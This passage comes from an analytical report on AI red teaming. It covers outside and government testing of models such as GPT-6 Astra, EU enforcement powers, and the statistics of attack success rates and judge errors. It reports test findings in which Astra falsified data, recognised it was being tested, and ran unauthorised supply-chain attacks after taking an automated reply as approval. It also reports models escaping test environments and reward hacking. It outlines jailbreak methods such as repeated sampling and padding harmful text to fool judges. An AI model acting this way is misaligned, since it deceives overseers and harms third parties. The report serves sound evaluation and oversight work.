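Some dangerous abilities also take a long time to appear. When OpenAI's staff had Astra attack a widely used browser, the model took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester with 48 hours who started the same experiment immediately would have had seven hours left for other tests.

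Apollo Research had three days to test Astra, with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read on only two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's reasoning also showed signs of recognising a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it was set to think, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. More time might have let Apollo build more convincing tests, but it would not necessarily have solved this problem.

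### Repair and retest

OpenAI asks its outside red-teamers to submit the full record of each attack so that its staff can reproduce it. The developer can then retrain the model, adjust a filter or increase refusals. According to the system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI changed what GPT-6.2, its successor to Astra, would refuse after noticing that resistance to jailbreaks had got worse.

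If a developer fixes a model after outside testing, the results apply to the old version. Ideally, the outside tester would test the new one, but by then the release date may be very close. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5 before launch, and that its external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak. However, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could not properly test that final version. The article concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This seems slightly harsh, since other outsiders apparently did test the final version, but the account of their findings also comes from OpenAI.

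Developers can do part of the retesting themselves by replaying old attacks. OpenAI did this with Astra and found no material loss of resistance. OpenAI also reports that, in a related test, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking jailbreaks and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The attackers had designed those prompts to beat earlier models, so Sol was likely to do badly.

### What the system cards contain

OpenAI's card for Astra has unusually detailed sections on outside testing. The table covers the main tests.

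| Tester | What it tested | Access | Time | Main result in the card | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Hacking ability | Isolated environments without public internet; state of safeguards not given | Not given | Solved 86 of 226 real-system challenges; Sol solved 34 | None to the model; Irregular is reporting the software flaws to those responsible |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and skills | Versions with production filters off, including a helpful-only one | Not given | 57.8% on a virology test, its highest score yet | None |
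| SecureBio | Biological safeguards | Safeguarded version | Not given | Refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse | None |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Near-final version with visible reasoning | Three days | Falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs | None |
| UK AISI | Attacks outside the permitted scope | Simulated environment; visible reasoning | Not given | Misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with a clearer ban on internet use | None; follow-up tests under way |
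| Gray Swan | Prompt injection | Version with safeguards on | Not given | 8.5% success within 15 attempts; 27.0% for Sol | None |
| Four unnamed firms | Jailbreaks | Special interface that revealed which safeguard had blocked an attack | Not given | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria | None |

The last column is the weakest part of the card. OpenAI describes a process for fixing problems that outside testers find, but does not link any specific change in Astra to these tests. The tests may have led to changes that the card doesn't mention, so a reader can't tell whether they made the model safer.

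Testers' own publications can include details that developers leave out. OpenAI mentions that Irregular's tests produced attacks on browsers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that the test setup had disabled the browser's content sandbox, so the attack it describes would not have fully compromised an ordinary browser. OpenAI gives only Astra's 52% for avoiding detection, while Irregular also reports that this was barely better than Sol's 51%.

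The card also reports two sets of results on what appears to be the same test, SecureBio's virology questions. OpenAI ran the questions itself and got 55.8%, or 63.1% when it counted refusals as correct. SecureBio excluded refusals and got 57.8%. All three figures are defensible, and close enough to suggest that nobody made a serious error. But a reader who compared one company's 63% with another's 56% could easily mistake a difference in how refusals were scored for a difference between models.

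Anthropic uses many of the same outside testers. Its system card for Claude Opus 5 includes UK AISI's tests in simulated computer networks and five measures of hacking ability. One of the five is CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that Irregular also ran on Astra. The earlier card for Claude Opus 4.6 has separate sections on outside testing by UK AISI, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. The overlap makes the two companies' models a little easier to compare, but it also means a blind spot at one or two small organisations could affect both companies' releases.

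Gray Swan's self-funded public tracker allows broader comparisons, including with Google's models. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits gaps in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Google's Gemini 4 models had the tracker's best results on prompt injection. If a developer could choose which outside test to put in its system card, it could easily make its models look good.

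### Which tests affect a release?

OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release a model. For Astra, it had a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group and a confidential report on the safeguards. Outside testers' results can inform this process, but the card describes no step at which a tester could stop a release.

Irregular's test probably came closest to influencing the decision. OpenAI lists it among the evidence for rating Astra "Critical" for hacking, a level that requires stronger safeguards even when only OpenAI's staff use the model. The definition of Critical refers to attacks on hardened, or well-protected, targets, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. OpenAI's own experts did see such attacks, in which Astra broke into the browser and an operating-system kernel. Irregular's results support the view that Astra was far more capable than Sol,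 but they would not have justified the rating on their own.

UK AISI found that in some simulations Astra created fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into other people's software. OpenAI published the finding and released the model anyway. Its reasons included its own tests, in which Astra behaved better than Sol, and a new system for monitoring customers' use. UK AISI also cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation. Still, the case suggests that a worrying outside result does not block a release by itself.

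Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria and released GPT-6.2 in November. This shows that safety criteria can delay a launch, but not that an outside tester caused the delay. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses separate headings for evaluations that help decide a risk level and for "additional informational assessments". This distinction is helpful, and other developers could easily copy it.

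The four firms' jailbreak tests were meant to find holes that OpenAI could close before launch. Such tests can be useful even if they never affect whether the model is released. Other results also help developers sell their models. In its summary of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic notes that the model achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, which is useful information for businesses choosing a model.

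### Businesses that build on the models

Companies that build products on these models use many of the same testing tools, such as Promptfoo and garak, but can't fix problems in all the same ways as the models' developers. The online shop from the earlier example cannot retrain Astra, but it can rewrite its assistant's instructions, remove some of the assistant's tools, add a filter or switch to another model.

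The shop can't rely on the developer's results, because its own choices affect how the model behaves. One such choice is whether to give the model a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm in 18.8% of tests without such a policy and 8.0% with one. Unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. The policy made much less difference to Astra, whose overall rate of harm went from 3.4% to 3.0%.

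The shop would need to run its tests through the same interface as its customers' conversations, because OpenAI's new monitoring system doesn't work the same way on all of them. The system can pause a conversation when Astra seems to be acting against the user's wishes, but OpenAI does not apply it to one of the interfaces that businesses use, and on another it sometimes can only send an alert.

The shop should also test again whenever it changes models, because a newer model can be worse in some respects, as GPT-6.2 was at resisting jailbreaks. Replaying the 12 successful attacks would show whether the old weaknesses had come back, but finding new ones would take a fresh run.

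## How do governments and regulators use red teaming?

Governments test AI models themselves, buy tests and testing tools from others, and pass laws that require developers to test. The United Kingdom and the United States mostly run their own tests. The European Union relies more on legal duties, though since August 2026 it can also demand access to a model and test it.

### The British and American testers

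The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began building its testing team in November 2023. It tests whether models could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether they can act without human control, and how well their safeguards work. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, argues for government testing on the grounds that a government tester has no commercial stake in the result and can draw on sensitive information about who might attempt an attack and how. But UK AISI thought the science was too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe.

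UK AISI was then piloting an approach that starts with quick automated tests, which take one to two weeks, including checks and a report. Worrying results lead to manual attacks for another week or two, and then to full expert red teaming, which can take several more weeks. All three stages could therefore last over a month, whereas Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. Starting with automated tests saves effort on models that look harmless, but only if those tests rarely miss anything, which UK AISI called an open question.

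AISI writes much of its own software. It has published the Inspect framework and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, which get around a model's safety rules across many requests, not just one. AISI says the method works against the best-defended systems. Another AISI team attacks the monitors that developers use to watch their own models.

Safeguards seem to be improving. UK AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry. But they still found a way around every system they tested. The increase also depends on one team's skill, and several hours of work would hardly deter a serious attacker.

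The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

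Both bodies depend on agreements with developers:

| Tester | Developers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Voluntary collaborations, under way by September 2025 |
| UK AISI | Google DeepMind | Research memorandum, December 2025 |
| UK AISI | Microsoft | Evaluation of high-risk capabilities and testing of safeguards, May 2026 |
| CAISI | Anthropic, OpenAI | Research and testing agreements, August 2024 |
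| CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Testing before and after release, May 2026 |

CAISI has renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. NIST says any product improvements that result from its testing are voluntary, so a developer that disagrees with a finding can apparently release the model anyway.

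The two institutes also jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, finding that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. Kimi K3 is open-weight, so testers can download and test it without the developer's permission.

### What government tests have found

CAISI's 2025 test of ChatGPT Agent is an early example of what a government tester can add. ChatGPT Agent was an OpenAI product that could browse websites and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI described the test in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws, but OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws unexploitable. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked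 the AI agent. This combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Someone testing only the software, or only the model, would probably have missed this attack. However, the account comes from the company whose product failed. The success rate of about half comes from one demonstration by expert attackers, so it does not show how often real users were at risk.

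In September 2026, UK AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack systems that nobody had asked it to attack. It gave a pre-release version a security-testing job in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure for Astra, about 12%, presumably because it covers different runs or counts something else.

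UK AISI then explicitly told the model that it could attack only the local systems on a list. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on a simulated internet target.

The result is harder to interpret because Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. A real user who read the question would presumably have said no, so the test may overstate how likely Astra is to attack when a person is watching. But companies increasingly leave agents to work alone, and there an agent that takes a vague automatic message as consent is a problem.

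By contrast, OpenAI's own testing found that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket, a software security vendor, complains that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card included them. Both results could be correct, since a model may respect limits in one kind of task and ignore them in another. A customer who saw only OpenAI's result would have had a much more favourable view of Astra.

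UK AISI considers it "possible" that Astra could attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, although OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block it. The main limitation is again that Astra suspected it was in a simulation. UK AISI also used earlier incidents to assess the model, including one in which its own test had led agents to act against real people and organisations. It acknowledges that this method is better at finding repeats of known failures than new ones.

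In December 2026 UK AISI published a capability evaluation that was more relevant to network defenders than to OpenAI. The models had to take over part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security and no planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. UK AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the test to stay difficult for much longer, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini*.

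The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and its systems lacked the latest security updates. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. Still, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to urge organisations to reassess their defences and warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. Test results can therefore be useful to a government even when they don't affect a model's release.

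### Governments as buyers

Government testers get outside help with some of their work. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped UK AISI build Zero Energy. UK AISI has also run a bounty programme for new evaluations and worked with Irregular to study how much computing a model needs before a hacking test shows what it can do.

In the United States, Scale AI has produced a chemistry test called DualChem under a research partnership with CAISSI that began in February 2025. It contains 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised this ambiguity, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also means outsiders can't check them. The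 government gets a test it didn't have to build, but Scale had an interest in presenting its own product well.

The European Commission has bought help more formally. In 2025 its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, put out a tender worth about €9 million for work on assessing risks that included chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of human control. The Commission can also hire experts to test a particular model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the detailed rules for such evaluations, it may invite applications and keep a standing list of approved experts, use ordinary EU procurement, or directly appoint members of its scientific panel.

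The Commission chooses the expert and receives the findings, whereas in commercial red teaming a developer such as OpenAI does both.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Releasing a model under an open licence does not remove these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Developers have longer to comply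 for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

It is less clear that the Act requires *outside* testers. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told journalists in November 2026 that developers of very capable models must use external experts to test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report. Her statement goes somewhat further than the text. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not specify who must do it, and the Act's introductory recitals refer to "internal or independent external testing".

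The firmer commitment is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up and the EU published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for qualified independent evaluators to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. Developers can voluntarily sign the code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral.

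A developer can skip the outside evaluation under two exceptions. The first applies if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already been through the process, and the second if the developer searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. Both are reasonable, since repeating a full evaluation for every small update would waste the time of the few people who do this work. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is similar enough to an old one. And because only a few dozen organisations do evaluations, it could fairly easily claim that none was available. The exceptions will therefore work only if the AI Office checks how developers use them.

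The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, and some of them covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the EU AI Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

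### The power to test without permission

If the written answers are not good enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It may first hold a dialogue with the developer, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 92. It can then demand access and fine a developer that does not provide it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) also describes powers to restrict a model's availability.

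The Commission consulted on draft rules for this access in March and April 2026, according to the law firm CMS (2026). It adopted the final rules on 20 July, and they entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*).

The final rules are broad. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state during a test, and for any access that the developer's own employees have. An outside tester with the weights could run methods such as GCG, the search for jailbreak strings that normally works only on open models. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise the developer could read the attacks and patch those weaknesses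 before the tester had finished.

Before appointing an expert to do the testing, the Commission must consider any ownership, staff or resources that the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Gray Swan and Irregular would have several such contracts to declare. The rules do not automatically exclude them, which is probably sensible, because a strict ban would rule out many of the people who know how to do the work. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission can end an appointment if there is serious doubt about the expert's independence.

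In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it needs preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The UK and US testing agreements don't seem to include a similar power.

However, it's unclear how far the Act applies before a model goes on sale, when testing could do the most good. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Specialists therefore doubt that it covers the 2026 incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's German report *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

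### Are government testers more independent?

UK AISI is in some ways more independent than a tester that OpenAI has hired. It does not depend on developers for its income, so it has less reason than a commercial firm to worry about losing a customer. It can also choose which risks to examine, and it published a result about Astra that was awkward for OpenAI.

But UK AISI still needs access to the models it tests. On 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request by saying that the developers were American companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted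 a model to UK AISI, and the UK had no legal power to make either company do so.

The break was not permanent, since OpenAI says UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. But a tester that relies on companies' goodwill for access has some reason to avoid upsetting them, even if they pay it nothing. I know of no evidence that UK AISI has softened a finding for this reason, and its report on Astra is some evidence that it does not.

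CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former officials cited in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). By November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, including its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a better-funded centre that kept its findings secret would help the government more than the public.

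CAISI still publishes some guidance. With two security agencies, it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but readers can't learn from general guidance how a particular model performed. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026 but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders can't judge how independent the testing is if they can see neither the criteria nor the results.

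A government can also have a stake in the outcome. NIST says that CAISI's agreements help the government understand "the state of international AI competition", and the White House wants American companies to stay ahead. CAISI's comparisons with foreign models therefore warrant some of the caution that readers would apply to a company's comparison with its rivals, although this stake does not make them wrong.

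The US administration is asking companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights non-profit, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. One role is to examine classified threats and compare companies on the same tests, which an auditor working for a single developer may be unable to do.

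The Commission has the strongest legal position of the three, because it can compel access and choose testers with no recent ties to the developer. But it has produced far fewer results so far. Virkkunen said in November that enforcement always starts with requests for information, and the enforcement steps she described had not gone beyond such requests. By then, UK AISI had published years of test results without having these powers.

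## Do the scores measure what they claim to measure?

Public and private testers tend to summarise their results as an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge counts as successful. This rate depends on the model, but also on how many attempts the attacker had, which denominator the tester used and how often the judge was wrong.

### What the rate divides by

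Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the term "attack success rate" is misleading, because published rates usually give the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. In the online shop example, the success rate was 12% per goal but only 0.7% per attack. A goal counts as achieved if any attempt at it succeeds, and there may be hundreds of attempts, so a tester can get a higher rate from the same model and attack by allowing more attempts.

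The rate per goal seems more relevant if the shop is worried about a determined customer who keeps trying. The rate per attempt is closer to what the shop would see if many people each tried once. However, the harness moved on from each goal after the first success, so most of the attempts went to the hard goals. If it had made all 20 attempts at every goal, the easy goals would probably have produced more successes, and the rate per attempt would have been higher.

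### How attempts add up

Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts give the attacker a 10% chance of at least one success, 100 give 63%, and 392 give 98%.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their new attack, which samples many replies under different settings, succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for jailbreak strings. Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, noticed that Huang's team had 392 replies to choose from for each request with the new attack, but only one with GCG. They reran part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. A single reply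 succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the chance that at least one reply in 49 would succeed rose as the settings made replies more random. Most of the apparent advantage of certain settings therefore came from asking repeatedly.

They also gave the smaller Llama 2 model 160 requests with no jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times at a very random setting. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the best jailbreak worked only slightly better than repeating the plain request.

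Repetition matters at ordinary settings too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 50 undisguised harmful requests. When they sent each request once, none of their three judges counted any reply as a success. When they sent each request 100 times, their strictest judge found at least one success for half of the requests. Llama 2 is old, and newer models may be more consistent, but testers who send each request only once cannot distinguish a model that always refuses from one that refuses 99 times in 100.

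The formula goes wrong when some goals are harder than others, as they nearly always are. Imagine 100 goals, of which one always succeeds and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1%, and after 100 attempts at each goal it's still 1%, not 63%. Putting an average into the formula therefore exaggerates what repetition can do. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by estimating how the difficulty of the goals is spread out. If a tester has measured the success rate after n attempts, their method predicts the rate after a larger number, N:

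rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − rate at n) × (n/N)^α

The tester estimates α from how often attempts at each goal succeeded. A small α means that many goals are close to impossible, so extra attempts raise the success rate only slowly. If 40% of goals are achieved within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the formula predicts that 76% will be achieved within 1,000. If all the goals were equally hard, the figure would be 99%. Feng and colleagues report that their predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. However, each estimate of α applies to one combination of attacker, model, judge and set of requests, so a tester would have to estimate it again for the next model.

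An attacker that learns from its failures also breaks the assumption of independence, but in the opposite direction, because its chance of success rises as it goes. This is probably why OpenAI's researchers found that an attacker working in sequence beat one making the same number of independent attempts. An attacker that keeps rewording one bad idea gains less from extra attempts than the formula suggests.

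Even the ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on the first attempt was ahead by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues tested another model with an attack that rewrites requests, which scored 64%, and one that uses fictional scenes, which scored 32%. The rewriting attack had up to 25 replies per goal, while the fictional one had a single reply. When both had up to five, the rewriting attack scored 16% and the fictional one 66%. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend plotting success against the number of attempts, which would give readers much more information than a single percentage.

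### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

A judge can miss a real success or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes it catches, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks it correctly counts as failures. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it reports that 8% of attacks succeeded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

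true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a reported success rate of 8%, the formula gives a true rate of (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85, or about 3.5%. In 1,000 attacks, about 35 would really succeed, and the judge would catch 32 of them. It would also wrongly flag 48 of the 965 failures, for a total of 80 reported successes. Most of the reported successes would therefore be false alarms, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time.

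The corrected rate is accurate only if the tester has estimated the judge's errors accurately. The true rate would be 1.2% if the specificity were 93%, and 5.7% if it were 97%. To know the specificity to within two percentage points, the tester would need people to label roughly 460 failed attacks. At a minute each, short replies would take a working day to label, but labeling that many records with hundreds of steps would be impractical. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides free code that corrects the rate and adds a confidence interval.

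This correction applies to single replies. False alarms do far more damage when a tester counts goals, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to raise one. With 20 attempts per goal and a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the judge would flag 64% of the goals even if the model never failed. At one false alarm per 200 attempts, it would still flag nearly 10%. These figures assume the judge's mistakes are independent, but a judge that misreads one reply may well misread the next in the same way. The shop's 12% could be mostly false alarms, which somebody could check by reading the 12 transcripts. That would take little time, but it wouldn't find successes the judge missed, which could be anywhere among the other 1,801 replies.

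### How good are the judges?

The problem has been known since at least 2024, when *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen) found that the usual scoring methods greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked compared with human judgement. One reason was that jailbreaks tended to make the model less capable, so a model could comply and still give a useless answer. The paper's StrongREJECT benchmark uses requests that call for specific harmful information, and its judge scores how useful the answer is.

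Nguyen and colleagues show how much the choice of judge can still matter. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and scored the results with three judges. The first only searched for refusal phrases, the second was a small trained classifier, and the third was a chat model, Qwen3-30B, that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. An attack that translates requests into less common languages scored 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7% respectively. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

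The chat model was not always the strictest judge. It scored the fictional-scene attack at 37.3%, while the classifier scored it at 0%. Without human labels, nobody can tell which was right, and the researchers do not claim that the differences between the rates are statistically significant.

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did have human labels. He compared four open judges on 596 replies that three people had each labelled, and the majority of labellers had found about 45% of the replies harmful. His figures imply that the four judges would have reported these success rates:

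| Judge | Harmful replies it caught | Flagged replies that were harmful | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained for the task | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (chat model) | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat model) | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (chat model) | 6% | 89% | 3% |

Gao did not tune his instructions to the chat models, and all three models are small, so a professional tester could presumably do better. But someone who saw only the last column would think four different models had been tested. Most of the two Qwen judges' flags were also correct, so a tester who checked only the flagged replies would have been satisfied with those judges.

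Gao then surrounded the unchanged harmful content with harmless text. This reversed between 57% and 100% of the chat models' correct verdicts, but only 3.4% of the classifier's. An automated search that could use the classifier's weights fooled it in 21 of 30 cases. Even if nobody is cheating, a model that habitually apologises before giving harmful help could get a better safety score than one that gives the same help without apologising.

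For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a balanced set, where guessing would be right half the time, four well-known judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. Combining judges did not solve the problem, because on some types of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer. The judges' errors had a large effect on how the attacks ranked. In one comparison, the attack that looked strongest could try thousands of variations of each request, which gave the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. That attack came last once the researchers had allowed for false alarms.

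However, people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most of a normal run, so the judges' overall accuracy in ordinary use should be much better than a coin flip. The finding is still worrying because a success rate depends heavily on the flagged replies. Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first, which would be an easy change to the shop's harness.

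These studies all used open judges, mostly small ones. A testing firm may use a stronger model, human reviewers or a program that checks what the target did, and its error rate may be far lower, but it would have to measure that rate to know. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from government institutes in nine countries and the EU, tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. But it is mainly about capability tests and doesn't cover red teaming or the interpretation of results.

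### What zero successes mean

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate could still be about 1%. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of failing 300 times in a row, so at 95% confidence the tester can rule out only rates above about 1%. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target would therefore be stronger evidence after 3,000 runs than after 30.

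In the shop's test, the attacker made 400 attempts and never got the assistant to give away part of the code. But those attempts covered only 20 goals, and attempts at the same goal were not independent. For estimating the success rate on other goals of this kind, the shop therefore has only 20 results, which allow for a true rate of up to 14%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 0.75% (three divided by 400).

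The calculation also assumes that the judge would have detected a success. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies automated judges of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, where the same problem arises even though the work isn't red teaming. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, but human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a measured rate for the judge's error rates, can't fix this because it gives an estimate of zero or less when the judge flags nothing. If a judge detects only a fifth of real successes, 300 apparent failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as about 5%, rather than 1%. A tester who reports zero successes should therefore have people read a sample of the apparent failures, or plant some known successes to see whether the judge detects them.

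### When can two rates be compared?

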